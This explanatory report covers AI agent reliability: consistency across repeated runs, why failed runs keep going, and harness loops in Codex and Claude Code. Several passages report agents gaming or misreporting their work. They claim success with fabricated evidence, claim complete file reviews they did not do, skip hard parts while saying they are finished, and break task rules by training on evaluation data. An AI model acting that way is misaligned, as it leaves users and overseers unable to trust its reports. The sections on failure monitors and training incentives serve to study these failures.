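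The results for confidence were mixed. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on 70% of the tasks for which it reports 70% confidence, and recent models, especially Claude models, have become noticeably better at this. But an agent that completes 70% of its tasks and reports 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, and its ratings don't help the user decide which results to check. The user also needs the agent to have good discrimination, measured as the chance that a random success got a higher confidence rating than a random failure. A score of 50% is no better than guessing. On GAIA, discrimination has stagnated or declined. On τ-bench it has improved, though only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 were at least modestly useful at picking out their own failures. The most accurate agent on the dashboard completes 80% of its tasks and has a discrimination of 54%.

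Recent models broke fewer rules on τ-bench, where the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. The researchers leave safety out of the overall score because an average would hide a rare catastrophe.

### Repeated runs on software projects

Neither benchmark involves a software project, and the researchers used only one harness for each, neither of them Codex or Claude Code. Several coding studies fill part of this gap. In *SWE Atlas*, Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) tested agents in their makers' own harnesses on 284 tasks that involved answering questions about a program, writing tests or restructuring code. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of models that anyone can download on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and similar requests. *When Coding Agents Outpace Review* (2026) covers 43 development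 jobs in established company codebases, and the figures cited from it below count individual requirements instead of whole jobs.

| Agent or model | Source | Runs per task | Success in an average run | Success in every run | Chance that the other runs all succeed, given one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | Raghavendra and colleagues | 3 | 43.5% | 29.2% | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | Raghavendra and colleagues | 3 | 41.9% | 29.2% | 70% |
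| Qwen3.7-Max | *When Coding Agents Outpace Review* | 3 | 53.3% | 33.2% | 62% |
| Devstral-2 | Bjarnason and colleagues | 5 | 63.5% | 49.1% | 77% |
| DeepSWE-preview | Bjarnason and colleagues | 5 | 34.4% | 15.5% | 45% |

The last column is the rate of success in all runs divided by the average rate for a single run. Once GPT-5.4 had succeeded at a task, it had a two-in-three chance of succeeding in both other runs. If every task had been equally hard for it, that chance would have been 19%. One success is therefore good evidence that an agent can do a particular task, but far from a guarantee. Whole jobs are harder to repeat than single requirements, and Qwen3.7-Max completed only 2 of the 43 jobs in all three runs.

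Inconsistent grading explains little of the variation between runs. In *When Coding Agents Outpace Review*, scores varied about 3.7 times as much between runs as between repeated gradings of the same code.

Bjarnason and colleagues found that two runs of the same task often diverge within the first few percent of their tokens, and that these small differences grow into different solutions. Setting the temperature to zero, which removes the deliberate randomness from a model's choice of words, did not prevent this, because the computation is not perfectly repeatable. In *WatchPoint* (2026), 113 of 980 coding tasks passed in one run and failed in another, both at temperature zero. Office tasks can vary even more. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), one model's score on the same business software task ranged from 0 to 0.68 out of 1, although every run started from the same state.

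The cost of a task also varies from run to run. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran agents with eight models four times on each SWE-bench Verified task. The most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. Success rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off, while agents in the expensive runs more often reopened and re-edited the same files. Expert estimates of difficulty only roughly predicted token use. About 7% of the tasks that experts expected to take under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task they expected to take over an hour.

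### When variation is useful

Consistency is not always desirable. Rabanser and colleagues accept that someone asking for campaign ideas does not want the same list every time, and suggest that users weight the dimensions to suit their purpose. Variation also makes retrying worthwhile, because a later run may succeed where an earlier one failed. DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks in an average run, but 52.9% at least once in five runs.

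In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays. They ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each. Identical runs differed more than the averages of the six pairings did, so a few runs were not enough to tell which pairing was best. Keeping the best of three attempts reliably produced a better program, but to benefit from this, the user has to recognize the good attempt.

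However, the seven highest scores all came from runs that broke the task's rules about data, for example by training on the file meant for evaluation. Anyone who kept the top-scoring run would have chosen one of these whenever the attempts included one. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka therefore reject the rule-breaking attempts before choosing among the rest.

### Do more capable models solve the problem?

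An agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, but Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs separate attention until accuracy is near 100%, and that current agents are far from that on realistic tasks. In their blog post, they estimate that unattended, high-stakes work requires 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before unpredictable failures stop mattering. They acknowledge that a straight line through their results would reach perfect reliability in three years, but they expect progress to slow because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

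The corrected scores support the objection more than this reply suggests. The four agents on the dashboard that complete more than 74% of their tasks all score at least 0.81 for outcome consistency, while the ten that complete between 27% and 72% score at most 0.73. Part of this difference follows from the formula, since raising *p* from 0.8 to 0.9 on every task lifts the score from 0.36 to 0.64, but users get more repeatable results either way. Greater accuracy has not reliably brought a warning before the remaining failures, as the most accurate agent's 54% discrimination shows.

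The dashboard has no model newer than GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so it doesn't show whether the GPT-6 family or the latest Claude models are better. *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark in which agents extend web applications, suggests that Claude Fable 5 may be more consistent than earlier Claude models. Over three runs, its average grade had a standard deviation of 0.004, compared with about 0.025 for Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6. But a steady average can hide inconsistent results on individual test cases. GLM-5.1 also had a steady average in *AgentLens*, while half of its test cases switched between pass and fail.

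### Humanity's First Exam

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tested the newest models in November, though on short questions instead of delegated tasks. They wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants, and models answered them without tools. The strictest score is the chance that a model answers all four variants in a family correctly in four attempts at each, for 16 correct answers in total.

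The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% on the strict score. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest at 92%, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74%.

Most of the drop from about 97% to 86% comes from having to get four different questions right, rather than from repetition. When the same five models answered a single question four times, they had a 95.5% chance of getting it right every time, only slightly below their single-try rate. A model that always missed the same 3% of questions and always answered the rest correctly could still fail 12% of the families. The 95.5% figure is therefore the better guide for someone who repeats exactly the same request, and the 86% figure for someone who needs several similar requests to go right.

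Everyday questions should cause fewer failures than these, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. People working with pen and paper answered 91% of the original questions correctly, but they weren't asked to repeat them 16 times.

Errors in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning did little to prevent them. Raising reasoning effort from low to high increased Gemini 4 Carbon's strict score from 55% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on vision tasks. An office agent that works from screenshots may misread a chart in one step and use the wrong number in every later step, and more reasoning will probably not help much. Giving the agent the underlying data, where the software allows it, avoids the problem.

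## Why does an agent keep working after success is out of reach?

A run can go on too long because the model keeps requesting commands when none of them can still complete the task. The software around the model can also keep the run going, for example through goal mode, compaction loops or polling (repeatedly checking whether something has finished). This section explains the model's part.

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. It examines 1,794 runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, such as repairing an old build or setting up a web server. A test suite checks only the final state of the machine. The researchers paired seven models with three harnesses (OpenHands, MiniSWE and Terminus2) and kept the 89 tasks that all 21 pairs had attempted. Of the runs, 610 succeeded and 1,184 failed. Claude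 Opus 4.6 drafted notes on each run, then two people read the whole record and settled every label.

The study's seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, all date from 2025, and the best pair passed only 45% of its runs. Newer agents fail less often on work like this, so the study is more useful for showing how failed runs unfold than for estimating how common they are. The 2026 studies of newer models cover only parts of the process.

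### Three moments in a failed run

For each failed run, the researchers marked three steps. The decisive error is the mistake that eventually made the run fail. Lock-in is the step after which the agent never recovered. The first visible sign is the first output that shows something is wrong, such as an error message.

| Moment | Median step |
|---|---|
| Decisive error | 7 |
| Lock-in | about 12 |
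| First visible sign | about 16 |
| End of the run | 27 |

The typical failed run went wrong in its first quarter. The median gap between the error and lock-in, the point where the run became unrecoverable, was only one step, although the medians for the two events are five steps apart. In 39% of failed runs there was no gap, while 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps after the error.

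For example, a GPT-5 agent had to build a website inside an existing repository, a project folder managed by the version-control program git. At step 2 it ran a command to find the repository and move into it. The move failed without an error message, and the agent assumed it had worked. By step 6 it had settled on the wrong folder, and it then wrote every page of the site there. No error appeared until step 23, when it tried to record the finished work and git reported an error because the folder was not a repository.

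For those 17 steps after lock-in, the run looked healthy because files appeared and commands worked. Printing the current folder's name at step 3 would have exposed the mistake.

"Lock-in" is a judgment made in hindsight. It means that no recovery followed, though one may have been possible. A person watching the agent could have rescued the website at step 22 by copying the files. The study also leaves out runs that timed out or broke off. Infrastructure trouble caused most of these, but they would also include any agent that kept working until it hit the time limit, so the figures for wasted work are probably too low.

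### What caused the decisive errors

Zhao and colleagues attribute 57.9% of decisive errors to misuse of information that the agent already had or could easily have checked, 32.8% to a lack of knowledge or skill, and 9.4% mostly to obstacles in the environment. Misuse of information was the largest category for every combination of model and harness, at 44% to 80% of failures.

The most common single cause, at 30.7%, was a false premise, meaning that the agent acted on an assumption it had not verified. In one run, a Gemini agent tried to create a shared folder in a required system directory using `sudo`, a program that runs commands with administrator rights. The machine returned "sudo: not found", which means only that the program is missing. The agent concluded that it lacked permission, created the folder somewhere else, set all the access rules there and then verified them. The check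 passed because the rules were correct, even though the folder was in the wrong place.

Another 14.9% of decisive errors came from ignoring or forgetting a stated requirement, and 24.0% from not knowing enough about the subject or the tools. An agent that doesn't know how to use a tool will often get error messages, but an agent acting on a false premise has little reason to stop, because its later steps can all work as intended.

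### What agents did once a run was lost

Only 18% of failed runs ended soon after lock-in. Zhao and colleagues sorted the rest by what the agent spent most of its remaining steps doing:

| Main behavior after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of all wasted steps | Median steps remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped soon | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repaired the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeated the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
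| Ran checks that could not change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Reported success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

Agents that repaired the wrong problem had noticed that something was wrong, but noticing led to the longest and most expensive continuation of the run instead of ending it. Each repair was plausible if the diagnosis was right, and each gave the agent a new result to react to. To break this cycle, the agent would have had to doubt its diagnosis instead of the latest repair.

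Of the runs that succeeded, 71% had recovered from at least one error. Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, compared with 12 for failed ones. Zhao and colleagues conclude that agents should limit how long they spend on a repair. The comparison supports this less than it seems to, because a successful recovery ends when it works, while a failed one continues until the agent gives up or runs out of steps. A five-step limit would also cut off many of the recoveries that succeeded. It seems safer to follow their milder suggestion, that an agent reconsider its diagnosis once a repair takes unusually long.

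Successful and failed runs contained visible error signals about equally often (74% and 72%). But the agent responded to at least one of these signals before it was too late in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed runs. Part of this gap may come from how responses were counted, because a successful run has no lock-in point and the agent therefore has the whole run to respond.

Agents also keep working after they have succeeded. Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026), in *Termination Lag*, saved the code after every step of runs on SWE-bench tasks and later ran the official tests on the saved versions. Claude Haiku 5.5 typically had a correct fix by step 9 and then worked for another 10 steps, while GPT-6 Luna continued for 6 steps after reaching one. The agents spent most of the extra steps running tests and rereading code, which is sensible because they couldn't see the official tests.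 But in 1% to 8% of the runs that reached a correct fix, depending on the model and task set, the agent later broke it and ended with a wrong answer.

These results make the behavior in the table less surprising. An agent usually gets no message that it has finished or can no longer succeed. It has to infer this from its own checks, and one more check always seems reasonable.

### Fabricated success

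In 26% of failed runs, the agent at some point claimed results or completion and backed the claim with false evidence. The table's 15% counts only runs in which this was the main behavior. In 84% of the runs with any fabrication, it began at or after lock-in, so Zhao and colleagues describe it as a response to failure, not a cause. The definitions partly explain this timing, because an agent that starts inventing results has usually stopped looking for a real solution, which is also what lock-in means.

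Newer models still misreport their work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok-4.6, to review every file in a folder. The files fit in each model's context, and reading a single distinctive line of a file counted as opening it. Even so, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. Of the reports on those incomplete reviews, 52.8% explicitly claimed a complete review and another 27.5% didn't mention the missed files. Fable 5 was the most thorough, opening every file in 47% of its runs, but it falsely claimed a complete review in 74% of the others. Agents that made this false claim missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

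Unlike the Terminal-Bench tasks, the reviews were feasible, and the agents stopped too early instead of too late. In both cases, the final message described the work as better than it was. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), 69.3% of the unfaithful claims overstated success. One agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded its changes to a different branch from the one the pull request followed.

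An agent's report of failure is much more believable than its report of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), all nine unsupported final reports were claims of completion, and none of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure conflicted with the record. The sample is small, but it suggests that a user with little time should check claims of success first.

Serious cases are rarer in everyday use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe overselling in 1.8% of real coding sessions. The 26% from Terminal-Bench is a share of failed runs and equals about 17% of all runs, still nine times the rate in real sessions. The lower figure counts only severe cases, real sessions include a lot of easy work, and a person in the conversation can object, which could explain the gap.

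### Why a monitor catches few failures in time

If most failed runs go wrong by step 12, a second model could in principle detect them and end them early. Zhao and colleagues tested this by giving Claude Sonnet 4.6 the opening parts of 600 runs, half of them failures, without telling it how they ended. For each part, the model judged whether the run was already past lock-in. Its alarms were right 82% of the time, but it raised very few. Its recall, the share of lost runs that it recognized as lost, was 18.2% when it was given only the task's name and 28.8% when it was given the task's main requirements. It flagged fewer than one failure in ten before lock-in, when a warning would have been most useful.

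The effect of the requirements depended on the kind of failure:

| Cause of the failure | Recall with the task's name only | Recall with the requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle in the environment | 38% | 42% |
| Ignored requirement | 3% | 22% |
| False premise | 15% | 32% |
| Lack of knowledge or skill | 12% | 30% |

A monitor can detect a blocked download from the agent's behavior, because the same command fails repeatedly. The shared folder's access rules are correct, so a monitor can detect that it is in the wrong directory only if it has the intended location. False alarms early in successful runs stayed at 2% to 3% when the monitor had the requirements, so the requirements did not simply make it more likely to flag runs.

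A much larger study, *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026), suggests that a run's early steps reveal little about whether it will succeed. The researchers trained monitors on 147,002 recorded runs to predict success. Because a monitor can score well just by recognizing hard tasks, they also compared successful and failed attempts at the same task. After 20,000 tokens, their best-equipped monitor ranked the successful attempt higher 50% of the time, no better than chance. In 216 of 224 settings, letting runs continue solved more tasks at a lower average cost than stopping some and starting again.

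This can fit with the finding that decisive errors come early if those errors don't show at first, as in the website run. The models in both studies were fairly old, however, and newer monitors do somewhat better. In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small models on the outcomes of finished runs and had them read three steps at a time. When GPT-5.6 Luna worked on SWE-bench Verified, their main monitor stopped 1% of the runs that would have succeeded and only 5% of the failing ones. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set, one version caught half of the failures, but the main monitor stopped 28% of the runs that would have succeeded. Claude Opus 5, monitoring Claude Sonnet 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified, caught 32% of failures, but with its fees included, each solved task cost about a third more than with no monitor.

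Even a correct warning may have no effect. *Wink* (2026) describes a monitor that sends corrective instructions to coding agents. Infinite loops were the most common problem among the sampled runs that recovered. The sampled runs that did not recover most often failed because the agent ignored the instructions.

### Does training teach agents to continue?

Companies train coding agents partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards attempts that pass automatic tests. Agents over-persist when they keep working after their own results show that they need outside help. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), who built the ImpasseBench benchmark of blocked tasks, attribute over-persistence to this training for completion.

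A common training method shows why this is plausible. The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt's score is its reward minus the group's average reward. Training makes actions from attempts with positive scores more likely and actions from attempts with negative scores less likely. If one of four attempts passes the tests and gets a reward of 1, and the others get 0, the average is 0.25. The successful attempt then scores +0.75 and each failure −0.25. An agent that stops and correctly reports that it needs help gets the same −0.25 as one that wastes 200 steps. If the task is impossible and all four attempts fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Training can therefore discourage an honest stop but never encourage it, unless the company adds a reward for stopping.

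Some direct evidence suggests that training changes persistence. Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-8B, to imitate a stronger model's completed runs, cutting off the examples after roughly 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 tokens. The copy trained on the shortest examples tended to quit after an error. Longer examples taught the model to recover, and successful attempts rose from 78 to 111 at 12,000 tokens, then levelled off at 110. With the 16,000-token examples, the model repaired one old program's build in seven of eight attempts, up from two, but it also took longer on tasks it could already do. It sometimes broke a working script while fixing a small formatting flaw.

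All the examples came from runs that the teacher had completed, so the small model had no examples of a good decision to give up. But the small model learned by imitating the teacher, not by reinforcement learning, and several of the differences on single tasks are small enough to be chance.

Other results count against the simple version of the explanation. According to *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026), when one attempt at a task fails and another succeeds, training penalizes every tool call in the failed attempt, including retries that worked. That should discourage stubbornness. *Learning to Persist in Visual Search* (2026) found that standard reinforcement learning did not reliably teach models to keep trying after a failed search of an image, and its method had to stop them from giving up. However, the penalty on retries disappears when a task is impossible, which is where it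 would be most useful, because no attempt succeeds and the model has no contrast to learn from.

In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) isolated this question in a toy world. Small models learned from millions of simple games that a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer works. For a reliable lock, the best policy is to try the key twice before switching. Before reinforcement learning, the models chose the hammer 22% of the time after one failure and 56% after two. After it, they did so 10% and 77% of the time. Training had made the models more decisive about both retrying and switching, without a general bias toward the familiar tool.

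The result reversed when the switch was rare in the original games. If it appeared in 1 of 232 relevant decisions or fewer, none of 90 rounds of training taught it, and the models became even less likely to try the hammer. At 1 in 232, four to eight times as much training taught the switch in 15 of 20 rounds. Stopping to ask for help may resemble this rare switch, with the further disadvantage that, unlike using the hammer, it doesn't win the game. These were tiny models in an artificial world, so the parallel is only suggestive.

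Agents that quit too soon are stronger evidence against the idea that training agents to complete tasks makes them go on forever. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes Claude Opus 4.5 and, less severely, Opus 4.6 skipping the harder parts of large tasks and then claiming to be finished. When asked whether it had followed the full instructions, the model typically admitted at once that it had not. *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026) reports a similar case in which Claude Code said it had dealt with 80 files but had opened only 11.

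The Redwood essay suggests that rewards on hard-to-check tasks may teach agents to skip difficult work without saying so. If a grader sees only the final report, an agent can score higher by silently skipping a difficult part than by trying and visibly failing. Cost may also contribute. Yoshua Bengio told Nolan that companies train models to solve problems without much computing power, "for obvious economic reasons". In the arithmetic above, deducting a little for every step would make short failures score higher than long ones, which would reward quitting early.

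A narrower explanation that fits both kinds of behavior is that training favors whatever its checks accept, and those checks rarely reward an honest report of failure. An agent gains by trying again when a strict test decides the result, but may gain by stopping and writing as if the work were done when a grader reads a summary. This remains a hypothesis because companies don't publish their rewards in enough detail to test it, and the models that Chen and colleagues tested differed widely in how long they persisted.

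Rewards also cannot explain every wasted step. The agent that built the website in the wrong folder received no error message for 17 steps after lock-in. A reward for stopping would not have helped unless the agent had also learned to check which folder it was in.

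## How can the software around an agent keep a run from ending?

An agent can correctly conclude that it has nothing to do for the moment and still be unable to end or pause its run, because the harness controls what happens after each command and message. The harness may wait for a reply that never arrives, or restart a model that has just reported that it is waiting. It may also lose the record of finished work, so the agent repeats the work, or it may retry a failing request without limit.

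Much of the evidence comes from people who reported problems on OpenAI's developer forum. Each post is a single account, so it can establish that a fault happens but not how common it is. There seems to be no public figure for how often runs stall or loop.

### Waiting for a reply that never comes

In *Codex stuck on "working" indefinitely, no token usage, no progress, no reconnect*, a user in Tokyo described runs that showed the status "working" for more than four hours while token use stayed at zero. The runs produced no output or error message, and restarting the task did not help. Another user recommended archiving the conversation and opening a new one. The problem later went away without the first user doing anything, and that user suspected OpenAI's servers were the cause.

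If the model or a command never responds and the harness has no time limit, the run waits forever. The model can't detect the problem because the harness doesn't call it again until the wait ends.

A run can hang when something it is waiting for never responds. In the Tokyo case, that was apparently the model's server. A command can also wait for keyboard input that nobody will type, and OpenAI's *Codex changelog* (2026) lists a January fix for one form of this. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a collection of OpenAI's release notes, lists a November fix for a terminal that stayed busy waiting for external tool servers.

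Some runs stall after the work is done. In *Codex tasks aren't completing*, a forum thread that appears to date from 2025, one user described asking the agent to restructure some code. The agent reported that it had finished after 3 minutes, but the pull request still did not exist more than half an hour later. Another user had seen tasks lock in this way for over a week.

A watchdog, a timer that aborts a run after a period of silence, can end a stall. In May 2026, OJamals (2026) proposed one for OpenAI's codex-plugin-cc plugin. Every sign of activity from Codex resets the timer, so a slow run can continue as long as it keeps producing messages. For the same reason, the watchdog can't stop an agent that keeps taking pointless steps.

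### Why waiting can cost more than working

An agent often has to wait for something outside its own run, such as a build, a test suite or another agent. An office agent may have to wait for a colleague's reply. In the basic loop, the agent can write "the tests are still running" and stop, but then a person has to restart it.

Codex's goal mode removes the need for that person. According to OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex*, after each turn the harness starts another if the goal is still unmet, active and within its budget. Willison (2026), in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, wrote that the feature relies mainly on two prompts that the harness inserts automatically at the end of a turn, one instructing the agent to continue and the other warning that the token budget is nearly gone.

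*Codex CLI /goal* (Vaughan, 2026) says that the continuation prompt requires the agent to check each requirement against files, command output or test results, and not to declare the goal complete on indirect signs alone. This is a sensible defense against agents that claim success too early. But if the goal depends on a test suite that needs another hour, the agent can't honestly declare the goal complete, and if it ends its turn, the harness starts it again. Unless the agent has some way to pause, it can only keep checking whether the tests have finished.

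The software consultancy Relux Works describes such a case in *Why Codex burns a weekly limit in a day*. One of its agents had delegated work to several child agents and was waiting for them in goal mode. Over 48 minutes, the harness started 173 continuations, about one every 17 seconds, and each reread between 120,000 and 470,000 tokens of context. The continuations stopped only when the model's provider refused further requests because there had been too many.

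Relux Works blames three features of Codex 0.154, the version of early September 2026:

- Goal mode restarts the model 0.03 seconds after a turn ends.
- It accepts that the agent is waiting only if the agent has checked a live process.
- The tool that lets an agent pause, `clock.sleep`, is switched on by default for only one model, GPT-6 Astra. The waiting agent used a different one, Muse Spark 1.3.

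### The price of an hour

An agent rereads its whole context at each step. If its context is 240,000 tokens and it checks a process every 30 seconds, it checks 120 times in an hour and reads 120 × 240,000 = 28.8 million tokens, even if every answer is "still running". If the harness instead sends only one message, when the process finishes, the agent takes one step and reads 240,000 tokens.

Caching narrows the difference in price, since OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal rate for cached text, according to Relux Works. But providers keep a cache only for a limited time, so they may charge the full rate when an agent resumes after sleeping for an hour. The table excludes the few tokens each check adds.

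| Way of waiting for one hour | Model calls | Tokens read | Cost, as tokens at the full rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every 30 seconds | 120 | 28.8 million | 2.88 million |
| Check every 5 minutes | 12 | 2.88 million | 288,000 |
| One notification, cache expired | 1 | 240,000 | 240,000 |
| One notification, cache still valid | 1 | 240,000 | 24,000 |

Checking every five minutes costs little more than one notification with an expired cache. Most of the waste comes from checking very often, so a harness would avoid nearly all of it by waiting a few minutes between continuations.

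Relux Works reports that an hour of waiting actually used 83 to 188 million input tokens, well above the example. This is plausible, because the context sizes it reports would give 52 to 203 million tokens an hour if each of the 173 continuations needed two model calls, one to check the process and one to end the turn.

### How far to trust the Relux Works figures

Relux Works also examined 3,808 of its own sessions from July to September 2026. The 52 that used goal mode, 1.4% of the total, accounted for half of the 59.2 billion input tokens. Goal sessions averaged about 570 million input tokens each, and ordinary sessions about 8 million. Over the summer, a $200 subscription hit its weekly limit 15 times, typically 23 hours after the week began.

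People set goals for their longest jobs, which would use far more tokens than a quick fix even with a perfect harness, so half of the tokens weren't necessarily wasted. To measure how many tokens went to waiting, someone would have to go through every goal session and separate the calls that checked on a process from those that did work.

Other reasons for caution are that the company sells help with setting up agents, wrote the article with Claude Fable 5.1, and has not published its session logs. The company first argued in the article that cached tokens count in full toward a subscription's limit, but struck out this important claim after a discussion on Reddit. OpenAI does not publish the formula for this limit, so nobody outside OpenAI can say what share of a weekly allowance an hour of checking uses.

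The mechanism is better supported than the totals, because Codex's source code is public and the article links its claims to it. Willison and Vaughan describe the same automatic continuation. Shi, in *Codex source dive goals*, found that the harness records token use and elapsed time from the start of each turn that belongs to a goal, and stops substantive work at a usage limit. Those counters track how much a run has used, without distinguishing working from waiting. Tech Dev Notes' *Codex CLI 0.141.0-alpha.3* (2026) recorded the arrival of the pause tool in June. The 0.03-second delay and the rule about live processes rest mainly on Relux Works' own analysis.

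Another user, newlido, described the same gap in *Feature Request*, writing that Codex cannot suspend a turn and resume it when an outside process finishes, so it must either check repeatedly or stop and rely on the user. To fix this, newlido proposed wake-up signals such as a changed file, a finished command or a set time. A reply signed "Mark G." promised to pass the request on to the team.

OpenAI may have changed this since. Its notes for versions 0.165 to 0.170, released between October 27 and November 18, mention no waiting state for goals and no wider access to the pause tool. But any of the ten versions between 0.154 and 0.165 could have included a fix.

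Relux Works' simplest advice is to use GPT-6 Astra for goals, since it can pause. A second case suggests that this may not be enough, because an agent that can wait longer won't necessarily do so. Tabbit's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) summarizes a Reddit post from September in which Astra, while waiting for its child agents, checked on them 47 times in a row, for 30 seconds each, and learned nothing new. Astra read 7.13 million tokens during those checks, about 68% of all it read in that turn. The post covers one session on one account, and Tabbit could not recheck it.

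### A goal that restarts an agent asking for help

The same restart can undo a correct decision to stop. In *Codex fail into looping for whole night with a goal*, a user set a goal and went to bed. At about 3 a.m. the agent, running GPT-5.5, asked for an authorization that the original plan did not contain. The user was asleep, and the agent repeated itself four or five times a minute until 9 a.m., sending some 1,400 to 1,800 messages and using up a $200 plan.

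The user thought the agent should have recognized the loop and worked around the obstacle. It is fair to expect an agent to recognize a loop, but it often should not work around a missing authorization, so asking was reasonable. In the basic loop, the question would have ended the turn, and the user would have found it in the morning with almost all of the allowance left.

Codex 0.132.0 changed goal mode so that it stops at a usage limit or when the same obstacle keeps coming back. That should stop a run that is missing an authorization. It evidently did not stop the waiting agent at Relux Works, perhaps because a still-running process doesn't count as an obstacle.

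### Losing track of finished work

A compaction summary can leave out important details. Anthropic, which also uses compaction in Claude Code, calls it "lossy" in *Using Claude Code session management and 1M context*. If the summary includes the user's request but not that the agent has already done part of it, the agent has good reason to do that part again.

This may be what happened to Doom666, in *Codex got stuck in a 9-hour loop*. The user, a beginner with a small website for work schedules, asked Codex for a minor change and left it running overnight. Codex announced what it was going to fix, compacted its context, then announced the fixes again and compacted again. It also brought up some problems it had already solved. By morning, after about nine hours, Codex had used the entire weekly allowance and still hadn't made the change.

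After the allowance reset, the user continued in the same conversation and the pattern returned. A new conversation in the same project, with the same request, finished the job quickly. This is useful evidence because only the accumulated context had changed.

It doesn't show what was wrong with that context, though. The summary may have been bad, or, as the user suspected, the old conversation may always have been close to its maximum size. Suppose the limit is 192,000 tokens, as in the first cloud version of Codex, and each step adds 1,000. If compaction leaves 20,000 tokens in the context, the agent has 172 steps before the next compaction, but if it leaves 180,000, the agent has only 12. An agent that needs 5 steps to reread the files and 10 to make the change will then run out of room every time, however good the summary is. Starting a new conversation would fix either problem.

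OpenAI has fixed errors in Codex that could help keep a run from ending. Two autumn releases corrected how Codex counts tokens when it decides whether to compact, one of them "to avoid premature compaction". According to a separate bug report that Vaughan mentions, a long goal can lose its continuation prompt during compaction, including the instruction to check each requirement against evidence.

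*GPT-5.6*, a forum post by a more technical user, describes a much larger failure. According to the user's own logs, Codex on Windows ran many sessions on July 29, 2026, that were supposed to produce images. In under 16 hours, they made about 25,660 model calls and finished no image. The logs for that day contain 399 compactions. Several sessions compacted 13 or 14 times within one minute, which left little more than four seconds between compactions, hardly enough for a step of real work. One session started up 76 times in 29 hours.

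In this case, compaction was probably as much a symptom as a cause. The app kept going blank and restarting, and the sessions kept checking for images that never arrived. When the user logged out and back in, the old sessions resumed. The logs contained no authentication, quota or image-generation errors, and the user had run bigger jobs earlier that month without trouble.

Closing the app does not reliably end a run. Since November, the Codex desktop app has automatically resumed interrupted local conversations from the past 24 hours when the user reopens it after a quit or a crash. This is convenient if a healthy run was interrupted, but it may also restart a loop that the user quit the app to stop.

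Compaction is common. SyFI TraceLab's *How many context compactions does a coding session undergo?*, an analysis of shared session records at the University of Washington, found at least one compaction in 17.4% of 2,739 Codex sessions and 4.4% of 5,319 Claude sessions. The Codex sessions that compacted did so about four times on average, and 1% of them compacted roughly 37 times or more. These figures measure how many sessions were exposed to the risk of a loop, not how many ended in one, and most of the sessions were presumably fine.

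A harness can also make an agent forget without compacting anything. On March 26, 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code to delete the model's older reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn. The model had not changed, but Anthropic wrote that the bug made Claude seem "forgetful and repetitive" (quoted in Willison, 2026). *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools* (2026), a study of bugs in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, has separate categories for agents that lose their progress and for context that a tool fails to carry forward.

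The closest thing to a public figure for how often this happens also concerns compaction. After Claude Code's source leaked, Toji OpenClaw reported in *3 Lines of Code Saved Anthropic 250K API Calls Per Day* that the program retried failed compactions with no limit. Some sessions failed 3,272 times in a row, and all users together wasted about 250,000 calls a day. Anthropic changed the program to give up after three failures. These numbers come from a blogger's reading of leaked code, and they count calls instead of runs. The daily total could come from a few dozen sessions as bad as the worst ones, or from tens of thousands that each wasted a handful of calls.

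### Loops with no effective limit

Claude Code's compaction bug is an example of what *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls an infinite agentic loop. This is a path through an agent program that can keep triggering model calls, tool calls or other agents, or keep adding to the context, with no effective limit on the number of repetitions. Loops are normal in agents, but they become a problem when the only way out depends on something the programmer doesn't control, such as the model's next answer.

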